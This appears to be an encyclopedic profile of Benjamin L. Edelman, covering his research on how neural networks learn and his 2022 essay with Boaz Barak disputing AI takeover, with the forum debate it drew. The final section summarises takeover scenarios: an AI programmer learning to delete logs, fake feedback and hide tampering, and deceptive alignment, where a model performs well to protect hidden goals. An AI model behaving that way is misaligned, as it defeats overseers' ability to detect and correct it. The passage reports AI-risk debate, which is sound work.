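# Benjamin L. Edelman: machine learning theory, AI risk and the security of AI agents

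## Education, career and the ideas his work depends on

Benjamin L. Edelman is a computer scientist who studies how neural networks learn. He became Agent Security Lead at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. His title refers to AI agents, which are language models connected to tools such as email, files or a browser so that they can carry out tasks. In 2022, while still a doctoral student, Edelman published an essay with the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak doubting that AI systems would overpower humanity through superior long-term planning. His views on AI risk are of interest largely because he had been proving theorems about learning before the essay and later worked on AI safety and security for the government.

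Author databases may mix up his papers with those of Benjamin G. Edelman, an economist formerly at Harvard Business School whose *Academic Publications* deal with online advertising and search. A bibliography page for *Benjamin L. Edelman* lists at least 17 papers between 2019 and 2024, or about 13 if a preprint and its published version count as one.

### From Princeton to government

Edelman's interest in theoretical computer science goes back to PACT, a summer programme for high-school students that the computer scientist Rajiv Gandhi runs. He earned his undergraduate degree in mathematics at Princeton, where he did research with Zeev Dvir and Ran Raz on algebraic complexity, the study of how many arithmetic steps a computation needs.

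Dvir and Edelman wrote a short note in that period, *Matrix Rigidity and the Croot-Lev-Pach Lemma* (2017). The rank of a matrix is the number of its linearly independent rows, and its rigidity is the smallest number of entries that must be changed to lower the rank to a given level. Leslie Valiant introduced rigidity in 1977 and showed that small, shallow circuits cannot compute a sufficiently rigid matrix. An explicit example of such a matrix would therefore prove a lower bound of a kind that complexity theorists have sought for decades. Dvir and Edelman ruled out a large family of candidates, the matrices whose entry in row x and column y depends only on x + y, where x and y come from a vector space over a fixed finite field. Some polynomial matches the function behind such a matrix at all but a few inputs, and the polynomial's own matrix has low rank by a then-recent lemma of Croot, Lev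 and Pach. So in a matrix with N rows, changing only slightly more than N of the N² entries can lower the rank well below N.

When the journal version appeared in October 2019, Edelman was a doctoral student at Harvard and Valiant was his adviser, according to Theory of Computing's *About the Authors*. Valiant, a Turing Award winner, founded the branch of theory Edelman was working in by then. The same note lists Edelman's interests as computational complexity, learning theory and game theory.

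At Harvard he belonged to the Harvard Machine Learning Foundations Group, which brings together theorists, statisticians, neuroscientists and people who build machine learning systems. Five co-authors recur in his work on neural networks:

- Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor, came to machine learning from cryptography and computational complexity.
- Sham Kakade, also a Harvard professor, works on the theory of machine learning, including reinforcement learning.
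- Surbhi Goel, now at the University of Pennsylvania, works on which learning problems have efficient algorithms.
- Eran Malach studies what networks can and cannot learn when small corrective steps are the only means of training.
- Cyril Zhang works on optimisation, the mathematics of those steps, and on models of sequences such as text.

In a seminar talk, *Studies in feature learning through the lens of sparse Boolean functions*, Edelman credited Goel, Kakade and Zhang as collaborators on his work on transformers, and all five as collaborators on a second project about how abilities emerge during training. His thesis, *Combinatorial Tasks as Model Systems of Deep Learning*, which Harvard dates to 16 May 2024, collects case studies in the same style.

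He moved into government work on the subject within months. NIST created his staff page, *Benjamin Edelman* (2024), on 5 November 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. The page lists him as Agent Security Lead. NIST last updated it on 2 December 2025, the latest dated confirmation of the post.

A fellowship may have brought him there. TechCongress, an organisation that places technologists in government, has a biography of him, *Ben Edelman*, on its website. In 2024 it announced a one-time, 12-month AI Safety Fellowship, its first programme in the executive branch. It planned to lend technical experts to federal agencies as a stopgap, and so show the agencies that they needed permanent ones. An independent board chose the fellows from applications with the names removed, and the stipend was $190,000 a year. On the application page, TechCongress called it the AI Security Fellowship,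 set the start for August or September 2024, and listed the Department of Commerce, NIST's parent, among the possible placements. Fellows could expect to work on model assessments and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

The dates fit Edelman's arrival well, but his biography has no mention of a fellowship and TechCongress runs other programmes. It is therefore only a reasonable guess that he held this fellowship.

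### What machine learning theory asks

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Researchers in machine learning theory study which rules a computer can learn, how many examples and how much computing time it needs, and why a learned rule should hold for new cases. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, counts Valiant's 1984 paper "A Theory of the Learnable" among the key works that gave rise to the field.

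In Valiant's model, examples arrive at random from an unknown source, and an unknown rule from a known family labels each one. A learning algorithm succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it produces a rule that errs on at most a fraction ε of new examples from the same source. The δ corresponds to "probably" in the model's name, and the ε to "approximately correct". The algorithm must also be efficient, meaning that its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the examples and with 1/ε and 1/δ. This requirement means the problem is not purely statistical, because the data may contain enough information to identify a rule that no fast algorithm can find. Much of Edelman's doctoral work concerns tasks of this kind.

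The learners in that work are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, applies a simple non-linear operation (such as setting negative values to zero), and passes the result on. With random weights the output is useless, so training adjusts the weights until the output is useful.

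The standard way to train a neural network is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The algorithm draws a small random batch of examples, measures how wrong the network's answers are, computes the direction to change each weight to reduce the error fastest, and moves each weight slightly in that direction. It then repeats this with another batch. Training error is the share of training examples that the network still gets wrong, and test error is the share it gets wrong among examples held back from training. A network that has only memorised its examples has a training error of zero and a test error no better than guessing.

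Language models are networks that predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a text. Nearly all of them use a design called the transformer, which computes how relevant every earlier word is to the current one and mixes in information from each according to its relevance. After training a model to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The system tries something and receives a numerical reward rather than the right answer, and SGD or a similar algorithm adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward may come after a single reply or only at the end of a long series of actions, and one subject of the 2022 essay is how far ahead a system learns to plan.

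### Two early papers

Classical theory does not easily explain why neural networks work. A large network has far more weights than training examples, and for most realistic problems some setting of those weights fits every training example perfectly but fails badly on new ones. SGD could reach such a setting but rarely does in practice.

In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and five colleagues, including Edelman and Barak, looked for the reason in the order in which a network learns. They proposed that SGD first finds something close to a linear classifier, which adds up the inputs with fixed weights and checks whether the total passes a threshold. The network then learns more complicated rules while keeping the simple one.

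Testing this takes more than a comparison of accuracy, because two classifiers can be right equally often on quite different examples. So the authors used mutual information, written I(F;Y), which measures how much the network's output F reveals about the true label Y. They then asked how much F still reveals to someone who already knows the output L of the linear classifier, a quantity written I(F;Y|L). The difference,

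I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L),

is the part of the network's success that the linear classifier accounts for.

The experiments covered four two-way classification tasks, three with images and one with artificial data. In each, the linear classifier explained nearly all of the network's early improvement. Its contribution then levelled off and did not fall, even when training continued until the network had fitted every example. One of the harder tasks split CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, into the first five classes and the last five. When the network first performed as well as the linear classifier, that classifier explained 80% of the network's performance. A random classifier of equal accuracy would have explained 31%. The gap is persuasive, though the abstract's phrase "almost all" slightly overstates the result on this task.

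Evidence for the later stages is weaker. Nakkiran and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on the same photographs and compared it with smaller networks of two, four and six layers. The six-layer network explained 72% of the large one's performance at the corresponding point, compared with 40% for a random classifier of equal accuracy. However, the stages were less distinct than in the linear case. They also proved, for a simplified linear model with noisy labels, that SGD can fit all the noise in its training data and still do as well as possible on new data if it starts near a simple solution. They could not say why the linear stage comes first, or what measure of complexity the later stages follow.

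Theorists have since made some progress on the second question. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) studies functions that depend on only a few of their many inputs. It relates training time to the function's "leap", roughly the largest number of new inputs that a network must learn at once before it can improve further. In that setting, too, SGD learns in stages. The proof covers two-layer networks trained, with some technical restrictions, on normally distributed inputs, which are very different from photographs.

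Edelman's other line of early work was closer to economics. In *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020) studied what happens when people know the rule used to judge them and change their behaviour to suit it. Such changes can be real improvements, though earlier research had mostly treated them as cheating. For example, a car insurer that offers a discount for a driving course may end up with customers who drive better, in which case publishing the rule helps everyone.

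Whether it does depends on what the insurer wants, and the paper separates three aims: to improve people's actual outcomes, to predict those outcomes accurately, and to learn which features cause them. A toy example shows that serving one aim does not always serve the others. The insurer can see whether a customer owns a car, drives a minivan or has a motorcycle licence, but cannot see how carefully the customer drives.

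- Owning a car does nothing for safety in itself, but people who buy a new one drive more carefully to protect it. A reward for ownership therefore improves outcomes.
- Minivan drivers are often cautious parents, so the minivan is a useful predictor. Someone who buys one for the discount becomes no safer.
- Learning to ride a motorcycle teaches people something about the road, which counts for +1 in the example's units, and also makes them more reckless, which counts for −2. The licence has a real causal benefit, yet rewarding it leaves people worse off by 1.

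Miller and colleagues had argued in 2020 that finding a rule that improves outcomes is hard because it requires working out cause and effect from observational data. Shavit and colleagues avoided this difficulty by letting the insurer experiment. In their model, a person's features shift in proportion to the rewards on offer, so the average outcome is a linear function of the rule. The insurer first publishes a rule that rewards nothing and records the average outcome. It then rewards each of the d visible features in turn and records how much the average changes. Those d changes give the direction of the best rule. The procedure takes d + 1 rounds and requires no knowledge of the hidden features or of how effort turns into results. The insurer can also test the rules at the same time on separate groups of customers.

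The other two aims need stronger conditions. The method for accurate prediction works when the insurer's initial rule overestimates the effect of people's efforts, and the method for recovering the true causes requires every relevant feature to be visible. All three methods assume that relationships are linear and that new people arrive each round, and the authors acknowledge that the insurer's predictions get substantially worse during the experiments. They thought the approach was best suited to cases where the outcome soon follows the decision, such as short-term creditworthiness, and poorly suited to predicting success over a whole career.

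## Doctoral research on how neural networks learn

In a 2024 thesis, Edelman argues that simple, mathematically well-defined tasks can serve the science of deep learning as model organisms serve biology. Biologists study fruit flies because they breed quickly and much of what is true of their genes is also true of other animals'. Edelman likewise sets two conditions for a good model system, productivity (work on it yields results) and transferability (the results carry over to the systems people care about).

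The dissertation's five case studies use sparse Boolean functions (yes-or-no rules that depend on only a few of many inputs), sparse parities, modular addition, the operations of finite groups, and Markov chains that a network must infer from a single sequence.

### Sparse parity

In a sparse parity task, each input is a string of random bits, and its label depends on the bits at a few fixed positions. The label is 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the strings have five bits and the positions that matter are the second and fifth. The string 01101 has a 1 in both places, so its label is 0. Changing the third bit would leave the label the same, but changing the fifth would make it 1. The learner gets only the strings and their labels, and has to find out which positions matter.

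With 50 bits, 3 of them hidden, there are 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 possible sets of positions. Edelman argued in a seminar talk that very few examples are enough to identify the right one. Two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all strings, so a wrong set matches the label of one random example with probability 1/2, and the labels of m examples with probability 1/2^m. After 25 examples, that is about 1 in 34 million for each wrong set, and the chance that any of the 19,599 wrong sets matches all 25 labels is below 1 in 1,700.

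Finding the survivor is much harder. A guess with two of the three positions right is correct on half of all strings, the same as a guess with none right, so a learner that relies on accuracy can't tell when it is close. It has to go through the sets more or less one at a time. A computer can do that instantly for 19,600 sets. With 10 hidden bits among the 50, there are about 10 billion sets, but 44 examples would be enough to identify the right one with the same confidence. In general, for k hidden bits among n, the number of sets grows roughly as n^k, while the number of examples needed grows only as k log n.

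This difficulty is provable for SGD, which computes each step from batch averages that are always slightly off. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) starts from a known lower bound for any learner that uses such approximate averages. An average accurate to within τ can correlate noticeably with at most about 1/τ² of the possible parity rules. T averages can therefore cover only about T/τ² rules, and the learner needs to cover roughly n^k. Greater accuracy takes larger batches, so the learner needs either many steps or many examples per step. The bound holds for every network design, provided the gradients are no more precise than τ.

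Other kinds of algorithm can avoid this limit. If the labels contain no errors, each example gives a linear equation about which positions count, and Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving such equations, finds the answer in about n³ steps. That method fails when some labels are randomly wrong. Cryptographers have built encryption schemes on the conjecture that every algorithm then needs time on the order of n raised to some multiple of k.

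### Flat error and hidden progress

Barak and colleagues trained networks on the task to see how close they would come to the limit. The designs included ordinary two-layer networks with 10 to 1,000 hidden units, small transformers and a single unit that computes a sine wave. The strings had 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which 2, 3 or 4 were hidden. Every training step used fresh examples, so no network could succeed by memorising.

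For nearly every combination of network design, task and training method, at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps at one or more of the four step sizes tested. Transformers, and networks with barely enough units for the task, were more sensitive to batch size and needed at least 16 examples per batch. On small tasks, the number of steps grew as n to a power proportional to k, the same form as the lower bound. The exponent was larger for longer strings, so the subtitle's phrase "near the computational limit" describes the small cases.

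Error usually stayed around 50%, no better than a coin toss, for a long time and then fell suddenly. Very wide networks with polynomial units were an exception and improved steadily from the start. Barak and colleagues thought the task worth so much attention because large language models also seem to gain some abilities abruptly as they grow or train for longer.

One possible explanation is luck. The batches are random, so the weights might wander aimlessly until they happen on the right set of bits, at which point the error collapses. Several findings count against this:

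- A blind search through the possible weights would take time exponential in the length of the string, however few bits were hidden. The same network with the same settings was in fact much faster when fewer bits were hidden.
- A random search sometimes succeeds at once, and its single most likely finishing time is the first try. In a million runs Barak and colleagues saw no success near the start.
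- Runs with the same starting weights but different batches had similar learning curves, so the randomness on which a search would depend made little difference.
- If every hidden unit were searching separately, a network with a million units should finish far sooner than one with a hundred. Beyond a certain width, extra units gave no further speed-up.

Networks also learned to find 3 bits among 50 when 49% of the labels were flipped at random, which makes it very unlikely that they were using Gaussian elimination.

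SGD works differently, which is easiest to see when the bits are written as +1 and −1, so that the label is the product of the hidden bits. Take a single unit whose weights all start at 1 and which is active when its inputs add up to more than zero. Training pushes the weight of bit i by the average of label × bit i, counting only strings that activate the unit. If bit i is one of the k hidden bits, it occurs twice in that product and cancels out, leaving a product of k − 1 bits. If bit i is irrelevant, the product has k + 1 bits. The unit is active when most of the bits are +1, and for short products like these, that majority vote correlates more strongly with the product of k − 1 bits than with that of k + 1. The hidden bits therefore get a larger push from the first step.

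In the five-bit example above, the push on each of the two hidden bits has size 3/16, while the push on each of the other three has size 1/16 and goes the opposite way. The gap shrinks to about n^(−(k−1)/2) as strings get longer. Detecting a gap of size γ takes about 1/γ² examples, or about n^(k−1) here. The information is therefore present from the beginning, but it is so faint that SGD needs many examples to accumulate it.

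Meanwhile the error stays flat, because the irrelevant weights are still large enough to mask the effect of the relevant ones. Barak and colleagues tracked the furthest any weight had moved from its starting value. This distance grew steadily, in a way clearly different from random drift, while the error did not change, and they call this hidden progress.

They also proved the shape of the error curve for a simplified network that multiplies k weighted sums, each over its own block of bits containing one hidden bit. Each relevant weight grows at a rate set by the product of the others, so growth is slow at first and then very fast. With three or more hidden bits, the share of training time the network spends with an error above 49% approaches 100% as the strings get longer.

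The proof for ordinary two-layer networks is less satisfying because it requires an even number of hidden bits, starting weights of +1 or −1, and batches of about n^k examples, which are so large that a single step reveals the hidden bits. In the experiments, even batches of one example worked, but Barak and colleagues left open why.

### Why transformers can cope with long inputs

Parity had come into this research through an earlier paper about transformers. A language model's input may contain thousands of words, only a few of which matter for a particular question. In *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021) asked how many examples a transformer needs to learn a rule that depends on only a few of its inputs. They proved that this number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, so going from a thousand inputs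 to a million roughly doubles the number of examples needed.

The proof works by counting functions. If the networks in a family can compute only a limited number of noticeably different functions, a network that fits enough training examples will very probably do well on new ones. The proof then shows that longer inputs barely enlarge the family. A transformer layer turns its relevance scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so small errors in the scores do not accumulate across positions, and only the largest error matters. Input length affects the count only through the number of positions at which the scores must be accurate, and the count depends only logarithmically on that number.

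Edelman and colleagues also showed that a single layer can compute any yes-or-no rule that depends on s inputs. They called the combination of the two results "sparse variable creation". The weights may have to be exponentially large in s, and the guarantee weakens as they grow, so it is useful mainly when s is small. In an experiment, they trained a one-layer transformer to recognise when three particular bits were all 1. The size of the training set it needed to avoid overfitting was consistent with logarithmic growth, in agreement with the theory.

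These results concern how much data is enough for a network that fits its examples to generalize. They don't establish whether SGD will find such a network. The transformer paper included experiments in which SGD did learn sparse parities, and *Hidden Progress* followed up on them the next year.

### Four later papers

*Hidden Progress* mostly assumed an unlimited supply of examples. In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) limited the number of examples. They proved a version of the lower bound in which network size, training steps, data and luck can partly replace one another, and carried out about 200,000 training runs to observe these tradeoffs. Wider networks learned parities from datasets much smaller than n^k, probably because each hidden unit starts with random weights, and a few happen to start with weights that let them pick out the right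 bits from little data. A wide network has more of these units.

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as on a clock face. Nanda and colleagues had found in 2023 that a transformer trained on this task learns to represent numbers as rotations around a circle, though many other solutions exist. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) offered an explanation based on the network's margin. The margin is the smallest gap, over all examples, between the network's score for the right answer and its score for the highest-scoring wrong one, with the total size of the weights held fixed. For addition modulo a prime p, the paper proved that if a one-hidden-layer network with squaring units is wide enough and has the largest possible margin, each unit responds to a single frequency of rotation, and every frequency appears in at least one unit. For p = 71,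 280 units are enough. The paper also proved similar results for finite groups, which generalise this kind of arithmetic. The theorem does not guarantee that training reaches the largest-margin solution, but the networks they trained came close.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, studied how transformers learn to use patterns in the text they are given. They generated each training sequence from a new Markov chain, a random process in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. To predict well, a model has to look up what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol in that sequence. Small two-layer transformers first treated all symbols as equally likely, then relied on how common each symbol was, and then abruptly switched to the correct method. When the researchers altered the chains so that symbol frequencies were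 useless, the models learned the correct method sooner, even when tested on the original chains. This suggests that the simpler, frequency-based solution had delayed the correct one, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues had seen simple solutions arrive first and persist.

For *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), Edelman and his co-authors trained transformers to predict the next move in online chess games between players rated up to a chosen level. Two models, trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300, both played at around 1500, but only at a low "temperature", a setting at which a model nearly always picks its most probable move. This works because players make different mistakes, so the most probable move is in effect the winner of a majority vote. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players, which *Transcendence* attributes to less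 diverse data.

### Whether toy tasks carry over

Even if all these results are correct, they may have little to do with large language models. Parity is especially open to this doubt because a partly correct solution does no better than guessing. On most real data, a partly correct solution does help. Nakkiran and colleagues, for example, saw networks trained on photographs start with a simple linear rule.

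Edelman partly answers this objection in the thesis by requiring that a good model system yield lessons that apply beyond the task itself. He also argues that simple training data can still produce "rich, unexpected results" that bear on the puzzles of current deep learning. That is plausible, but it has to be shown for each task separately.

*Pareto Frontiers* tests most directly whether lessons from parity apply to real data. Edelman and colleagues used 16 classification tasks with real tabular data, on which neural networks often do worse than random forests (large collections of decision trees that vote). Tabular data resembles parity in some ways, since many columns are irrelevant and the answer can change abruptly with the relevant ones. Making networks wider and starting each unit with only a few non-zero weights had both helped with parity. On the tabular tasks, greater width almost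 always helped and sparse starting weights sometimes did, and some of the resulting networks beat carefully tuned random forests. Edelman and colleagues call these tests preliminary. The results are good evidence that lessons from parity can apply to real data, but only for small networks and tabular data.

For modular addition and Markov chains, the case rests instead on mechanisms that other researchers had already observed in trained transformers, so the theory explains something that was not invented to suit it. These mechanisms are the rotations and a lookup mechanism known as an induction head, which had also been observed in language models.

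Later work has tested some of these simplifications. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that the induction-head study assumed unlimited data and did not explore what happens when the distribution of chains changes. The first criticism is fair, but the second is a little too strong, because the study did test models trained on altered chains against the original ones. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the chess result by distinguishing three ways a model can outperform its sources, one of which is cancelling out individual errors. They used simulated experts and an artificial body of facts, so their paper does not settle whether the theory holds for ordinary text.

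In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, fourteen theorists (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) count solvable idealised settings among five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging. But they value accurate predictions of typical behaviour above the worst-case bounds that make parity interesting, and they expect the theory to break down in "many small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases". If so, results from handcrafted tasks may not hold for realistic networks either.

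The central finding of *Hidden Progress* holds up against this objection better than most because one clear case is enough to show that a network can keep improving while its error curve stays flat. Showing that a particular leap in a language model's abilities came about in the same way would require measurements inside the model. In his seminar talk, Edelman limited the explanation to "some 'combinatorial' tasks" and included the sudden gains that come with larger networks in a closing list headed "Still mysteries".

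## The 2022 essay on AI takeover, written with Boaz Barak

On 22 November 2022, eight days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Barak and Edelman published *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* on LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI risk. The essay also appeared on Barak's blog, Windows on Theory. The organisers of the Future Fund's prize competition on the future of AI had suggested that they write it. Earlier that year Barak had explained why he was not a longtermist (someone who gives great weight to humanity's distant future), and he had also written about reaching human-level AI by building ever larger models.

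In the forum version, Barak and Edelman describe the essay as "somewhere between an ordinary collaboration and an adversarial one" and closer to Barak's views than to Edelman's. Edelman's own opinions are clearer from his replies to readers, posted as benedelman, where he conceded several points. He does not explain in either place how he became interested in AI risk.

Edelman and Barak expected AI to surpass people within a few decades at software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of scientific research. They also expected people to use it for war and manipulation, but left those dangers aside. They argued against the loss-of-control scenario, in which AI systems pursuing their own long-term goals overpower humanity. They thought their claims were more likely true than false, and said they had written more confidently than they felt in order to be concrete.

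### Two hypotheses and two companies

The argument depends on a distinction between short-term and long-term goals. Short-term AI produces something that people can judge once it is finished, such as a program, a bridge design or a won game of chess. Long-term AI plans and pursues strategies over years, and nobody can assess such a strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out. Barak and Edelman define a system as having a goal if pursuing that goal is the simplest explanation of its past behaviour.

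They argue that loss of control requires two hypotheses to be true:

1. There will be a powerful AI with long-term goals.
2. In several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful.

Edelman and Barak accept the first hypothesis for the sake of argument and dispute the second. They argue that a hostile long-term AI would have to defeat people who had powerful short-term AI of their own, so comparing it with unaided humans is misleading. They imagine two competing companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. The second hypothesis implies that the all-AI company would win easily.

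An "AI advisor" in this thought experiment simulates the effects of a decision and justifies its advice with something measurable. It might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share. An "AI CEO" chooses a strategy that has no such short justification, much as a chess program may sacrifice its queen because it has examined every possible reply. A company would have to follow that strategy blindly for years to benefit from it. Barak and Edelman doubted that boards would agree to this, and saw little or no evidence that such intricate plans work in an unpredictable world.

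A reader of the blog objected that engineers and scientists plan for the long term too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before anyone knew whether it would work, and Grigori Perelman eventually turned it into a proof. Many executives, the reader added, plan only for the next quarter. The objection partly weakens the essay's argument, because a research programme can be as hard to judge in advance as a corporate strategy. The distinction between short-term and long-term goals still holds, but some of the work that Edelman and Barak assign to short-term AI may belong in the long-term category.

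In the forum discussion, one commenter doubted that the human chief executive would have much left to do. The commenter argued that a person can read perhaps 1,000 pages of company reports a day, while an AI running Amazon could take in roughly 30 million times as much raw data. If short-term systems analysed all that data and the human merely approved their conclusions, the company would in effect have built a long-term planner out of short-term parts. Barak replied to a similar point that chief executives are rarely the cleverest people in their companies, but are not mere accessories to their engineers.

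People might also trust a human more than an AI. Barak credited another commenter, Yafah Edelman, with the point that people would put an AI in charge only if it were better by a huge margin. This helps humans only if the AI has to ask openly for power. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, pointed out that it could also pose as a person or hire one as a front.

### Chaos and chief executives

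The first of the essay's six claims is that better information processing yields smaller gains over longer time horizons. In weather forecasting, the essay's model for this claim, powerful computers beat simple rules by a wide margin over a few days, but errors accumulate, and beyond some point the best forecast is little better than the seasonal average. Barak and Edelman expect economies and politics to behave similarly, so a superhuman planner would have little long-term advantage over a competent one.

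Kosoy called this a misuse of chaos theory in an exchange listed under *All of boazbarak's Comments + Replies*. A chaotic system loses information about its starting point if it moves within fixed bounds, but resources and technology have grown for centuries and are still far from any physical limit. Barak answered that a simple rule best captures the predictable part of such growth, and that complex rules are more sensitive to noise. Kosoy thought this needed a more rigorous argument. Barak's reply also concerns prediction more than planning. Someone who cannot foresee the next decade can still gather money and allies, and adjust as events unfold.

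As evidence about people, the essay has a table of average scores on the Swedish army's entrance tests, with men's later occupations and pay. These are some of its figures:

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802,000 |
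| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675,000 |

Barak and Edelman reason that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean. But heads of large companies score lower than doctors, though they earn three times as much.

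The data can't support much of this. If companies hired the top 1% of candidates on the sum of ten independent and equally important qualities, including intelligence, the people they hired would average only about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, almost exactly the figure for heads of large companies. Doctors may score high partly because medical schools select students by their grades. Among chief executives, scores rise steadily with the size of the company. One commenter cited a study of the same Swedish data, "Are CEOs Born Leaders?", which found that ability rises modestly with a company's assets and its chief executive's pay.

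A larger problem is that no human has scored anywhere near what a superhuman system might. Barak acknowledged that he could not rule out a large benefit at an IQ of 1,000, but saw no evidence for one. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano called the inference from the table the weakest point of the essay, and Edelman agreed that it might be. Edelman added that even if cleverer chief executives performed better, short-term AI might provide all the benefits of the extra intelligence.

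Barak and Edelman also expected diminishing returns in persuasion, and were sceptical that AI could gain much power by manipulating people. They remarked that anyone who has tried to get a bone from a dog knows how little intelligence helps. In the forum discussion, one reader replied that a person is much better at this than another dog, because the person can distract the dog or offer it something it wants more. Another noted that dogs cannot follow a sophisticated argument, which makes them a poor guide to how far people can be persuaded. Kosoy pointed to the enormous effects of manipulation in history and politics.

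### Five claims about how AI is built

The second claim is that engineers may be able to extract powerful short-term components from a long-term system. For example, designers of the chess program Stockfish borrowed ideas from AlphaZero, which had learned the game by reinforcement learning. Christiano did not consider this a successful extraction and knew of no compelling example. Edelman, speaking only for himself, thought extraction would more likely than not be extremely hard.

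The third claim is about the fear that an AI could improve itself without limit by rewriting its own code. According to "scaling laws", a model's performance depends predictably on its data and computing power. Barak and Edelman infer from this that better software alone might soon bring diminishing returns. Christiano replied that research keeps lowering the amount of computing needed, and estimated that doubling research effort cuts it by a factor of four. Edelman answered that new designs seem to change the exponent of a scaling law very little, so more computing power could make up for a worse design. This still leaves plenty of room for rapid improvement, because a fourfold reduction in computing is valuable even if the exponent stays the same.

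Another reader challenged the essay using *Hidden Progress*, the parity paper Edelman and Barak had co-written. Networks learning parity improve smoothly by one internal measure, yet their accuracy jumps suddenly, so a smooth scaling law doesn't rule out sudden new abilities. In the exchange that followed, Barak pointed out that graphs of such jumps usually have a logarithmic scale, so each improvement takes a very large increase in model size. Lawrence Chan, a commenter, agreed that the scale makes many jumps look sharper than they are.

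The fourth claim is about learning from delayed rewards. Suppose a system receives a reward only after a series of actions, and has a 90% chance of avoiding a dead end at each step. It will get through 10 steps about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), but 100 steps only about 0.003% of the time, or once in some 38,000 attempts, and it will learn almost nothing from the other attempts. A chess program can play millions of games and return to earlier positions, but a company cannot go back and repeat a decade of decisions.

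The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the starting probability. At 0.99 per step instead of 0.9, the system gets through 100 steps 37% of the time. A system that starts out competent can therefore learn from much longer tasks, and rewards along the way would help further.

The fifth claim is therefore that some powerful systems will learn from short-term objectives such as predicting the next word. Barak and Edelman expect later experience on the job to matter much less than this training. They estimate that a worker takes in about 2 million tokens (words or fragments of words) a year, compared with a trillion for a future model. They equate the trillion with 5 million years of reading, but the correct figure is 500,000 years, which is still large enough for their argument. Christiano accepted that such training makes AI relatively worse at long-term tasks, but he noted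 that language models already learn a good deal about long-run events by predicting text. He thought developers could quickly train these models further to pursue distant goals.

The last claim is that a long-term goal will emerge reliably from short-term training only if it helps with the training objective or is correlated with it. Edelman and Barak imagine an AI programmer that also writes the tests for its own future work. It could accept a low score today for writing a faulty test that would make every later task easy. They argue that it would have no reason to if its training rewarded each task separately. Similarly, GPT-3 could have made its own text highly predictable by repeating "blah" forever, but it didn't, because it had learned to predict text written by people.

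Kosoy answered that evolution selected only for reproductive success and still produced humans, who want many other things. In an exchange listed under *All of benedelman's Comments + Replies*, Sam Marks, an AI researcher, suggested a different way a system could come to behave as if it had a long-term goal. A company could train it on the short-term task of writing plans as good as an expert's, then have it carry out the first step of each plan and write a new one. Edelman called this an interesting middle ground between short-term and long-term AI, though closer to long-term.

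### Routes to takeover that the essay leaves out

Christiano's main objection was that Barak and Edelman had considered only one reason why the second hypothesis might be true, namely that developers would train AI to plan far ahead because they wanted it to. Christiano described two others. (In 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, which Edelman joined later that year.)

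One scenario begins with a company that trains an AI programmer on results, such as server load and users' comments in the first hour. This rewards good code, but also deleting logs and faking comments. The company discovers some of the tampering weeks later and trains the model to avoid it. The model may learn not to tamper, or to tamper only in ways that nobody will discover later. The second lesson would give it a reason to care about events long after the task is over, although the company wanted only short-term work. Christiano guessed there was a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem.

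Edelman replied that this required businesses to ignore a danger that would hurt them. He thought even a superhuman system would find it very difficult to cover up tampering almost perfectly, and that some of the damage would show. He compared a misaligned AI to a dishonest employee, whose employer suffers much of the harm, whereas other people suffer nearly all the harm from a company's carbon emissions. Another commenter expected employers to respond to each scandal by training away the visible misbehaviour, which would leave its cause in place while AI took over more of the economy. Edelman conceded that the argument would be convincing if outsiders suffered nearly all the harm, and said he was very uncertain whether they would.

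Christiano's other route is deceptive alignment. If a model acquires some arbitrary long-term goal during training, it has a reason to perform well, because training would otherwise change that goal. Many different long-term goals would lead to good performance, but very few short-term ones would. It is hard to tell from a model's behaviour which kind of goal it has. Christiano estimated about a 25% chance that this would become a serious problem, soon enough to matter and resistant to simple fixes.

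Edelman found the story "speculative but a priori plausible". He gave several reasons for doubt:

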